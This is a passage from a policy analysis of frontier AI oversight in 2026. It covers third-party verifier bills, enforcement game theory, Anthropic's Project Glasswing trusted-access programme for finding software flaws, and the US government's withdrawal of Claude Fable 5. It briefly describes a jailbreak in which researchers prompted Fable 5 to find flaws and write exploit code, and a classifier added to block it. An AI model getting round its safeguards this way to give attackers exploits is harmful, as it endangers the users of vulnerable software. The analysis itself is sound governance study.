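| Who accredits verifiers | California's Government Operations Agency | The Commerce Department |
| Who must hire one | Nobody | Developers above 10^26 FLOP with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Who pays | The developer may pay, but the fee cannot depend on the result | The developer hires the verifier, and Commerce writes rules on conflicts of interest |
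| What the verifier sees | Whatever the developer agrees to show | All the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs |
| How standards change | Verifiers propose methods, and the agency reviews its criteria regularly | Verifiers propose methods and a way to keep them current, and lose their licence if the methods become obsolete |
| What follows a failed check | No set consequence | The developer must respond within 14 days, and the verifier must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours |
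| Effect on lawsuits | The audit counts as evidence | The verifier is immune except for wilful misconduct, but the developer is not |

Under the federal bill, a verifier must report at least every six months. It sends each report to the developer and Commerce at the same time, so the developer can't withhold a bad one from Commerce. If the verifier decides that new information invalidates an earlier finding, it must file another report within seven days. If the warning came only in the next scheduled report, open-weight models might already have caught up.

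The bill is weaker on making developers fix problems. A developer that withholds information or fails to respond faces a fine of up to $1 million a day, but there seems to be no fine for responding with an inadequate plan. Commerce can suspend a model only when a catastrophic risk is imminent. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the independent verification model and campaigns for it, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to be able to make companies close gaps earlier. Trahan's November outline would let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). As of 29 November, Trahan had not released the full text.

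The outcome the bill sets is also hard to apply. A developer must reduce catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh it. Suppose a model brings $50 billion in benefits a year and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The model passes if the yearly chance of a catastrophe is below 0.5%. Two verifiers who put that chance at 0.1% and 1% would reach opposite decisions, and nobody has the data to say which of them is right.

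The test also applies to each model separately, so it does not get stricter as the number of developers grows. If ten developers each had a model that barely passed, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year would be almost 5%.

Neither system could start quickly. California's agency has until January 2028 to publish its criteria, almost three years after McNerney introduced the bill. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce would have 180 days to write licensing rules, and developers would have a year to hire a verifier after Commerce licensed the first one with room for clients. If Commerce took the full 180 days, the deadline for hiring a verifier would be at least 18 months away. Once running, the system could respond to a new danger within weeks.

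### Firms that adapt

A developer that fails a check may change its conduct just enough that the verifier has to catch it again. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models this as a game between a regulator and a firm. The regulator commits to a way of detecting violations. The firm decides whether to do something harmful and, if it is caught and punished, whether to pay for a redesign that produces a modified violation.

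When there is a limit on penalties, the game has three equilibria, or stable patterns of behaviour in which neither side gains by changing its strategy:

- *Full compliance*: the firm never starts the harmful conduct.
- *Harm until recognition*: the firm starts, and stops when the regulator catches it.
- *Persistent redesign*: the firm modifies the violation each time and carries on.

A simplified model, which is not the paper's own, shows where the boundaries come from. Suppose a violation earns the firm b a month and lasts T months on average before detection. The penalty is S and a redesign costs R. The firm complies if bT is less than S, because even the first violation loses money. It keeps redesigning if bT is greater than S + R, because each new version earns more than the redesign and the next penalty cost together. If bT is between S and S + R, the firm violates once and stops when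 caught.

Take b = $1 million, S = $2 million and R = $1 million.

| Average time to detection | Gain from each version | What the firm does | Cases for the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | $12 million | Redesigns every time | 1 a year |
| 4 months | $4 million | Redesigns every time | 3 a year |
| 2.5 months | $2.5 million | Stops when caught | 1 in total |
| 1.5 months | $1.5 million | Complies | None |

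Cutting the detection time from 12 months to four triples the regulator's work and prevents no harm, because the firm replaces each version as soon as it loses the previous one. Faster detection helps only when it takes less than three months. Jin and colleagues find a similar threshold in their model, below which extra spending on AI monitoring can produce congestion instead of deterrence.

AI can also help the firm. If it cuts the cost of a redesign to $200,000, the regulator has to detect violations within 2.2 months to stop the firm, where 2.5 months used to be enough. Jin and colleagues likewise find that the threshold rises when firms can use AI to redesign more cheaply.

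The threshold also affects how many firms a regulator should watch. Suppose 100 inspectors can watch 100 firms and detect violations in four months, or watch 60 firms and detect them in 2.4 months. Watching all 100 stops nobody, because four months is too slow. Watching 60 stops those firms from continuing once caught, but leaves the other 40 unwatched. Making firms pay for their own inspectors would avoid this choice.

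The federal bill's continuous assessment seems better than annual audits, since a verifier with ongoing access to a laboratory's staff and systems should notice a redesign sooner. The bill's penalties are less impressive. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, or about $55 million a day, a fine of $1 million for each day of a violation is less than 2% of revenue over that period.

Anonymous users are much harder to deter. Someone who misuses a model through a false account loses almost nothing when the host closes it, and can open another for a few dollars. Because S and R are both close to zero, continuing the misuse is worthwhile however quickly it is detected.

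### Verifiers who want to keep their clients

A verifier that depends on developers for its income has a reason to be lenient with them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that turned mortgages into securities paid the agencies that rated those securities, and could consult several agencies before hiring the one with the most favourable view. Many of the securities that received top ratings later collapsed.

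Developers shopping around for a verifier is a problem even when every verifier is honest. If each verifier has an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model, a developer that can consult five of them has a 41% chance of finding at least one that will approve it. The outcome depends on the most optimistic verifier, as in the unilateralist's curse.

The FRONTIER Act makes this harder by sending every report to Commerce, but developers would still choose their verifiers and could replace a strict one. In *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, from Rep. Trahan's office, Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, describes the targets as a "handful of companies". A verifier with one or two of them as clients could hardly afford to lose one. California's ban on fees that depend on the result helps a little, but a verifier could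 still hope to have its contract renewed.

A certifier can also fail because its client deceives it. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of the French company PIP for years while PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone. TÜV announced its visits in advance, and PIP hid the evidence. The FRONTIER Act's access rules should make such deception harder, but employees are often the first to know what a company is hiding. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

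*Liability* would make verifiers pay for careless work. The FRONTIER Act mostly rules this out. An injured person would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and a verifier that had followed the rules could not be found to have committed it. The sponsors presumably feared that no verifier would enter the market if one catastrophe could bankrupt it. Liability would be a limited deterrent anyway, because a verifier worth $100 million can't pay for $1 billion of damage.

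*Random assignment* prevents developers from choosing their own verifiers. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned environmental auditors to factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, paid them from a common fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully than those working under the usual system, in which factories chose and paid their own auditors. The factories they audited also polluted less. The experiment combined several remedies, so it doesn't show how much random assignment would achieve alone, but it is still the best reason to think the problem can be fixed.

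In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to certain securities, but Congress replaced the plan with a study, and issuers still choose their own agencies. For AI, random assignment would weaken the competition for clients that Hadfield and Clark's proposal relies on. The government could restore some of that competition by assigning more work to verifiers whose findings hold up.

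The FRONTIER Act's main remedy is loss of accreditation. Commerce must revoke a verifier's licence if a model the verifier approved turns out to fall short, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer didn't make. This penalizes leniency, but it also encourages verifiers to list every flaw they can think of to protect themselves, which would leave officials to work out which ones matter.

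Revocation also requires someone to discover the bad work. If a lenient verifier doubles a client's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.2%, the client would still go 500 years on average before causing one, so Commerce can't rely on disasters to expose bad verifiers. The bill lets Commerce order a fresh assessment to check a verifier's findings, like the rechecks in Gujarat, and using this power regularly would probably do more than the threat of revocation alone. But Commerce would need its own experts to judge the results, so private verifiers don't remove the need for a capable agency. Commerce may also hesitate to close one of the few firms able to do the work.

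### Who is within reach

Private verification suits identifiable firms with something to lose. A developer that wants to sell to hospitals or defend itself in court has a reason to obtain a good report. A hostile group running downloaded weights does not, and verifiers wouldn't know who was running them. Verifiers can still affect such groups indirectly by checking how well developers protect unreleased weights from theft.

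American verification rules would only partly cover foreign developers. The FRONTIER Act covers companies operating in American or foreign commerce, but Moonshot and Z.ai probably fall below its financial thresholds for compulsory verification. The United States would also struggle to collect fines from a company with no American assets. *Regulatory Markets* suggests that private verification could support global trade rules and also work in China. A Chinese developer might then accept a verifier to sell abroad, but a developer that gives its weights away and doesn't need foreign customers would not have that incentive.

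Verifiers may not have enough staff even for the largest American developers. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who wants mandatory government testing, argues in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace it. The FRONTIER Act would require an annual report to Congress on how many verifiers there are and whether they can meet demand.

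A market of verifiers should be most useful when there are hundreds of small firms to check, yet the federal bill would require licensed verifiers only for a few very large firms. Automation might make wider coverage affordable. The bill already requires developers to publish information about new models in a machine-readable format, and software could compare that information with test results or flag a missing report.

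Human reviewers would then become the bottleneck. Suppose software checks 100,000 records, of which 100 show a real violation. If it catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the other records, reviewers receive 90 real cases and 999 false alarms. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.1% cuts their workload from 1,089 cases to about 190. Raising the detection rate to 99% would catch only nine more violations. This supports Jin and colleagues' conclusion that, when review capacity is short, the software's precision matters as much as how intensively it searches.

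Liability insurance could also reach small firms. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) argues more generally that markets can reduce AI risk by measuring and pricing it. An insurer that has to pay for a client's accidents has a stronger reason to inspect the client properly than a verifier that loses nothing when its client causes harm. The insurer also has a reason to charge careless firms more.

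Small firms would probably buy too little cover unless the law required it. Suppose a firm with $10 million in assets has a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 million a year, but the firm can lose only what it owns, so its own expected loss is $10,000 a year. It has little reason to pay more than that for safety or insurance. If the law required $1 billion of cover, the premium would be at least $1 million a year, and the firm would have a strong reason to accept an inspection that lowered it.

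Insurers need past claims to set prices, and AI catastrophes have produced none. They also need their clients' losses to be mostly independent. If one flaw in a widely used model let attackers harm thousands of insured firms at once, the claims could exceed what the insurers could pay. Insurance is therefore better suited to frequent, moderate harms, such as data breaches through a badly secured AI product, than to the rare disasters the FRONTIER Act is meant to prevent.

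## Defenders first: Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Laws and verification schemes can take a year or more to start working. A developer can act much faster because it controls who gets its new model. *Trusted access* means giving a model, or some of its features, only to vetted users, usually defenders, before or instead of a general release. The best documented case began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to organisations that maintain important software so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar model.

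### What Mythos Preview could do

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance. One flaw, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to go from ordinary user access to complete control of the machine.

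The software's maintainers had fixed these examples by the time of the announcement, but Anthropic's security researchers wrote in April that over 99% of the flaws they had found were still unfixed.

Defenders also want a model that can find flaws, so this skill alone was a weak reason to hold back Claude Mythos Preview. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write for Anthropic that they worried most about the model's ability to build exploits and join them into complete attacks. Anthropic had no safeguards that could reliably block this, and thought nobody else did either. Such safeguards are hard to build because attackers and defenders make many of the same requests. For example, an engineer may need a working exploit to check that a repair holds.

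### Who got access

Eleven organisations joined Anthropic at the launch: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could search their own code and open-source code, and would share what they learned as far as they could. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in model usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

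On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first, and estimates that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. The announcement also acknowledges that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need the best tools, about a thousand times as many as had them.

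Access widened again later in the year, although a US government order interrupted access to the successor model, Mythos 5, in June. Anthropic at first restored it only to a set of US organisations. In August the company announced $35 million in credits for groups that help open-source maintainers, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. In October it introduced three tiers of access that security professionals can apply for, and moved the Glasswing partners into one of them.

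### OpenAI's version

OpenAI began with tiered access, and as of May 2026 its *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* describes three tiers. The default model typically refuses to write an exploit for a published flaw and tells the user how to apply for access. Vetted defenders get the same model with more precise safeguards, for work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and checking fixes. The third tier, GPT-5.5-Cyber, is the most permissive. It allows authorised practice attacks and comes with stronger identity checks and account controls.

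In deciding whom to trust, Anthropic started with organisations whose software many others depend on, while OpenAI put more weight on who the user is. OpenAI had opened an earlier cyber model to thousands of developers, according to Neowin's *OpenAI doubles down on cyber defense*. It released GPT-5.5-Cyber more cautiously, starting with defenders of critical infrastructure.

OpenAI's approach can reach more defenders, but it is also more likely to admit an attacker. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 is an attacker and the checks catch 90% of attackers. A programme with 200 applicants will probably admit none, while one with 100,000 will admit about ten. Anthropic faces the same problem as it tries to reach hundreds of thousands of defenders.

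### One flaw from discovery to installation

Billions of devices use WolfSSL, an open-source program that helps them check whether they have connected to the genuine server. Mythos Preview found a flaw in it that would have let an attacker forge the certificates this check depends on. The attacker could then have run, for example, a fake bank website that looked real.

A flaw found by the model starts as a *candidate*, since the model may be wrong. Anthropic sends some candidates to one of six outside security firms, which reproduces the problem and writes a report. Anthropic reports a larger number directly, as it did here after its own staff had checked the flaw. Either way, it tells the maintainer privately and follows the industry convention of publishing details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a fix if one comes sooner. Until then, it publishes only a cryptographic hash of the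 report, which reveals nothing about the contents but later lets anyone confirm that the report hasn't changed.

| Date in 2026 | What happened to the wolfSSL flaw | Days since the report |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Anthropic logged the flaw and reported it, and the maintainer replied | 0 |
| 8 April | WolfSSL released a fix | 13 |
| 9 April | WolfSSL made the flaw public | 14 |
| 13 April | The Canadian government urged users to update | 18 |

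The first two rows come from Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl*, the third from MITRE's *wolfSSL ECDSA Certificate Verification* (2026), and the last from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *wolfSSL security advisory (AV26-344)* (2026).

The process worked well up to this point, but a fix protects only the devices that install it, and the timeline doesn't show when that happened. Hackread's *wolfSSL Vulnerability Hits IoT, Routers and Military Systems, Update to 5.9.1 Now* (2026) warns that many routers and home appliances may never get the update because their makers no longer support them. Debian's *CVE-2026-5194* still listed three older releases of Debian, a widely used version of Linux, as vulnerable after the fix had reached its development versions. Debian had classed the flaw as minor, though Anthropic and wolfSSL rated it critical. The flaw matters only when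 certain other signature types are switched on, which may explain some of the disagreement.

Publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. The wolfSSL flaw became public a day after the fix, so most users did not get a 45-day head start.

A flaw in Ghost, a program for running blogs and news sites, shows that a quick fix doesn't protect sites whose owners don't install it. Claude found the flaw before Project Glasswing began, and Anthropic's *ANT-2026-69D8H6RP · tryghost/ghost* records a report on 15 February and a fix the next day. Yet in early May the Chinese security company Qianxin began to see hacked Ghost sites, and it eventually counted more than 700, including sites belonging to Harvard and Oxford. SecurityWeek's *Ghost CMS Vulnerability Exploited to Hack Over 700 Websites* adds that one file used in the attack is dated 16 February,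 the day of the fix. The attackers may therefore have started preparing that day, while the owners of the hacked sites left the fix uninstalled for about 11 weeks. Most of the victims Qianxin warned didn't reply.

### How many flaws people found and how many they fixed

Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software by 22 May, according to Anthropic's first progress report. The report gives no total of how many they fixed, but some partners clearly moved fast. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Palo Alto Networks put more than five times the usual number of fixes into a release.

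The record for open-source software is much fuller because Anthropic runs a public dashboard. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) lists the dashboard's figures as of May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
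| Fixed, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Fixed, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

(The first May figure comes from the progress report and counts only Mythos Preview's findings, while the November figures include other Claude models.)

Between those dates, the number of reports grew by about 150 a week and the number of fixes by about 23. The backlog of reported flaws without a known fix tripled, from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. At 23 fixes a week, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear it, even if Anthropic stopped reporting new flaws.

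This seems inconsistent with Anthropic's statement in May that a serious flaw takes two weeks on average to fix. If every report took two weeks, only about 300 would be open at any time. The average presumably covers only flaws already fixed, so it leaves out slow cases that are still open. It also covers only serious flaws, and maintainers may reasonably leave minor ones for later.

Maintainers hear of flaws only after a long delay. In November, about 28,000 candidate flaws had been neither reviewed by an outside firm nor reported to a maintainer. The firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but only 1,862 of the reports sent to maintainers had come through the firms. Duplicates and known bugs account for some of the difference, but Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report everything that people have confirmed.

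The maintainers then run out of time. Many are volunteers, and maintainers were already getting a flood of poor AI-generated reports. Several told Anthropic that they were badly short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down. Companies that fix their own code do not have this problem. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws, over three times as many as the open-source effort had fixed by November.

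### How reliable the counts are

Not all of the 37,966 candidates are dangerous vulnerabilities. The outside firms confirmed 94% of those they reviewed, but that share includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers don't plan to fix. The model also tends to overrate severity. By May, reviewers had examined 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview rated serious and confirmed that rating for 62% of them.

*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found a wider gap nearly five months into the programme. Among flaws rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as serious, while maintainers rated 51.3% as serious. Anthropic claimed 421 fixed flaws on its dashboard, but Garrity found only 202 in its detailed ledger. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability information, but anyone can repeat the comparison because the records are public.

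In November, Anthropic lowered three of its totals because many of its reports turned out to be duplicates (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). The reported number of fixes could be too low, because maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it. Even if the true number were twice as high, three quarters of the reported flaws would still be open.

### The Treasury clearinghouse

When several companies search the same code with similar models, they will often find the same flaws, and a maintainer may have to read five reports about one bug. In July 2026 the US government launched a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to reduce this duplication. The Treasury leads it, with help from the Pentagon and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). According to the White House (2026), it will let government and industry receive and patch vulnerabilities at a speed and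 scale "never seen before".

Companies take part in Gold Eagle voluntarily, and it can't make anyone fix anything, as SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) points out. The presidential order behind it also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, perhaps including frontier models. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) lists this as a parallel instruction. Gold Eagle might help a small hospital indirectly by speeding up a supplier's fix, but someone would still have to install the fix.

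By its launch, Gold Eagle had begun taking in and ranking flaws and coordinating checks on scanning, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026). In August CISA introduced software that checks incoming reports, removes duplicates and opens a case in the agency's existing system for each report that qualifies. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) describes it as a supplement to what companies already do. There seems to be no published count of flaws fixed through Gold Eagle.

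Banks have a particular reason to hesitate before sharing their security flaws. American Banker's *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* notes that the Treasury had promised to keep banks' scan results private and away from regulators, while Gold Eagle is meant to share findings across government. Avi Gesser, a lawyer who advises financial firms, thinks the biggest risk is handing over information about sensitive flaws without knowing who will see it. A list of unrepaired flaws in American banks would also be very valuable to spies.

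In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, Geller (2026) reports that experts found the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to fix first. That seems fair, because sorting reports saves maintainers time but doesn't write or install repairs, which are the steps with the longest queues.

### What the design gets right and wrong

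A developer can start trusted access whenever it chooses, without waiting for a legislature. Trusted access also made screening easier for Anthropic, which had to decide whether a few hundred organisations were trustworthy. A general release would have needed safeguards that could tell good requests from bad ones among millions of users.

Installed repairs keep their value as the number of attackers rises. But the restriction covers only one company's model, so it loses most of its value once another developer releases a similar one.

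Anthropic's choice of partners is easy to defend on efficiency grounds. If Microsoft repairs Windows, it protects millions of organisations that could never use Mythos Preview themselves. But this leaves a private company to decide which defenders come first, and it does business with many of them. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. A large bank can lobby more easily than a water company, and a small software maker whose product runs in every rural clinic may not know whom to contact. Anthropic itself suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be a better home for large projects of this kind.

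Outsiders can also gain access to the model through a partner. If each partner independently had a 1% yearly chance of letting an outsider use it, the chance of at least one leak in a given year would be about 39% with 50 partners and 87% with 200. Because the model stays on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control, Anthropic can cut off an intruder once it notices one, which it could not do if the weights were published. Leaking the lists of unrepaired flaws would be worse, because nobody can withdraw a leaked list, and the lists grow whenever the model finds flaws faster than people fix them.

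The approach also does little for equipment that nobody can update, such as an old router running wolfSSL. Its owner has to replace it, disconnect it or put other protection around it. Anthropic advises organisations to tighten default settings, require a second proof of identity at login and keep detailed logs, because these steps help even if a device never gets a fix.

### Whether defenders used the time

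In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. But in August, about four months after Glasswing began, Z.ai unveiled GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits. By then, maintainers of open-source software had fixed 421 of the candidate vulnerabilities Claude had found, or fewer than one in 50, according to Anthropic's dashboard.

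Some of that was unavoidable. If a maintainer uses the full 90 days allowed by convention, only about a month of a four-month lag remains for everyone else to install the fix. If the maintainer takes two weeks, three and a half months remain, but the Ghost attacks show that some users still won't install the fix in that time. Anthropic's funding may also have been part of the problem. At launch, it offered $100 million of model use and $4 million in donations. A model can draft repairs as well as find flaws, but the scarcest resource was maintainers' time.

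Large companies that control their own code seem to have used the time well. Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks did, and Anthropic says Microsoft and Oracle were also issuing more fixes or issuing them faster. Most open-source projects could not keep up. The delay still helped, because 421 flaws were repaired, probably starting with the serious ones. But at the present rate of repair, another few months of restricted access would achieve little unless someone pays for more people to review and fix the code.

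The evidence is thinnest on the most important question, whether the flaws are being fixed and the fixes installed. Anthropic promised to report within 90 days on the flaws its partners had fixed, but its May update gives only examples. Without a total, outsiders can't tell whether most of those 10,000 serious flaws have been fixed. There is also no good measure of how many users have installed the fixes. The 700 hacked Ghost sites are under 1% of the more than 100,000 that use the program, but the others may have updated or may not have been attacked yet. Researchers could measure how many systems have been updated, at least among those that face the internet, because they can often tell from outside which version of a program a website runs.

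## Government approval case by case: Executive Order 14409 and the Fable 5 withdrawal

Anthropic decided for itself who could use Claude Mythos Preview. The US government began to take part in such decisions in June 2026, when the company released the next models in the series. An executive order invited developers to show officials new models before release. Ten days later, an export-control letter led Anthropic to withdraw its best models from all users within hours.

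### The order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. He had rejected a stricter draft on 21 May because he feared it could weaken America's lead in AI. That draft would have required a 90-day review before release, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order*.

The order's final text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". The order describes developers' participation as voluntary. They can ask whether a model they are building will qualify, then give the government access for up to 30 days and help it choose "trusted partners", who get the model early to protect critical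 infrastructure.

The benchmark measures only hacking, so a model that was mediocre at hacking could escape designation even if it could help someone make a pathogen. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes letting an intelligence agency lead the evaluation of commercial AI as a significant choice, and warns that the voluntary terms could become requirements.

The 30 days end on the date the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners, which may be well before the public gets it. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* notes that the order doesn't limit how long those partners can have the model before the public does.

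Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing of new models. But it leaves in place the powers that agencies have under other laws, and the Commerce Department soon used one of them.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Project Glasswing partners.

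At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before the company could give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

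| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signed the order |
| 9 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Commerce required a licence for foreign access, and Anthropic disabled both models |
| 26 June | Commerce let selected US organisations use Mythos 5, and OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 |
| 30 June | Commerce lifted the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restored access |
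| 8 July | The government reportedly approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6 |
| 3 August | The White House said its review framework was complete |

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone, but at the government's request it first gave access to only about 20 partner organisations. The administration approved these customers case by case, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release*, so that intelligence agencies could look for threats before hostile users got the model. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* notes that the list was secret and that nobody could apply to join it. OpenAI complied but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and other users.

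The White House has not published the framework, so what outsiders know about it comes mostly from leaks. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either, and that it exempts open-weight models. During a review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log their access.

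In September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued federal agencies over the secrecy (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The government then gave it 132 pages of records, which revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). In mid-October *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed basic unknowns, such as which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

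### The dispute over the jailbreak

The government acted because of a *jailbreak*, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Officials feared that hostile users could do the same and gain access to abilities that Anthropic had reserved for vetted defenders.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the government had made its own assessment of the risk, according to S&P Global (2026). Officials also complained that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had not taken the problem seriously enough when they called him, Mowshowitz reports in *AI #173*. Amodei had also resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited by Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a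 two-week government standoff*.

Anthropic answered that the jailbreak had exposed nothing unique to Fable 5. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every model the company tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own older and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) warned that applying the same standard to all developers would essentially halt new releases. The company still supported a legal process through which officials could block unsafe models.

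Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but the government has published no evidence contradicting the result. Withdrawing a model prevents harm only if attackers can't get the same help elsewhere, and the public evidence suggests they could. Officials might still reasonably have wanted a pause on 12 June, because they did not yet have the results of the next two weeks of testing, and someone who finds a narrow jailbreak may soon find a broader one.

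The eventual fix was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. Anthropic says it blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags harmless coding requests more often, which hinders ordinary programmers and defenders.

### Whether access is an export

Export-control law covers goods and technology that leave the country, as well as *deemed exports*, in which someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person. An engineer in California who gives a foreign colleague a controlled chip design may need a licence, just as if she had sent it abroad. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export.

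But someone who uses a hosted model receives only its answers, not its weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this a release of technology is a considerable stretch, and compares it to cloud computing, which Commerce has treated as a service outside these rules. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three opinions from between 2009 and 2014 in which the export bureau said that remote access to software is not an export. Congress is also considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators think it lacks that power now.

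Commerce's best reply would probably be that access may transfer part of the technology through distillation. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories distil its models. But the comparison with ordinary software weakens this argument, because the rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

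Under another theory, which Harvard Law Review attributes to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, a model's answers could be controlled technology if they contained information needed to make a controlled item. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and named no such items.

The letter's breadth adds to the doubt. It applied to foreigners from all countries, but one of the two provisions it relied on concerns military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never have to decide.

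A wider approval system would face a larger legal obstacle. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that no US agency has general authority to restrict the release of frontier models. Under the "major questions doctrine", courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides matters of great economic or political importance. The paper predates the Fable letter, but its reasoning suggests that Commerce would struggle to defend a series of such letters as a substitute for a licensing law.

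### Licensing in practice

A licence is permission that someone needs before acting, with a penalty for acting without it. Developers do not formally need permission to release a model, but critics argue that they need it in practice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, bases this argument on the sequence of events. The government forced one developer's models offline, the next developer limited its launch when officials asked, and officials then approved the full release.

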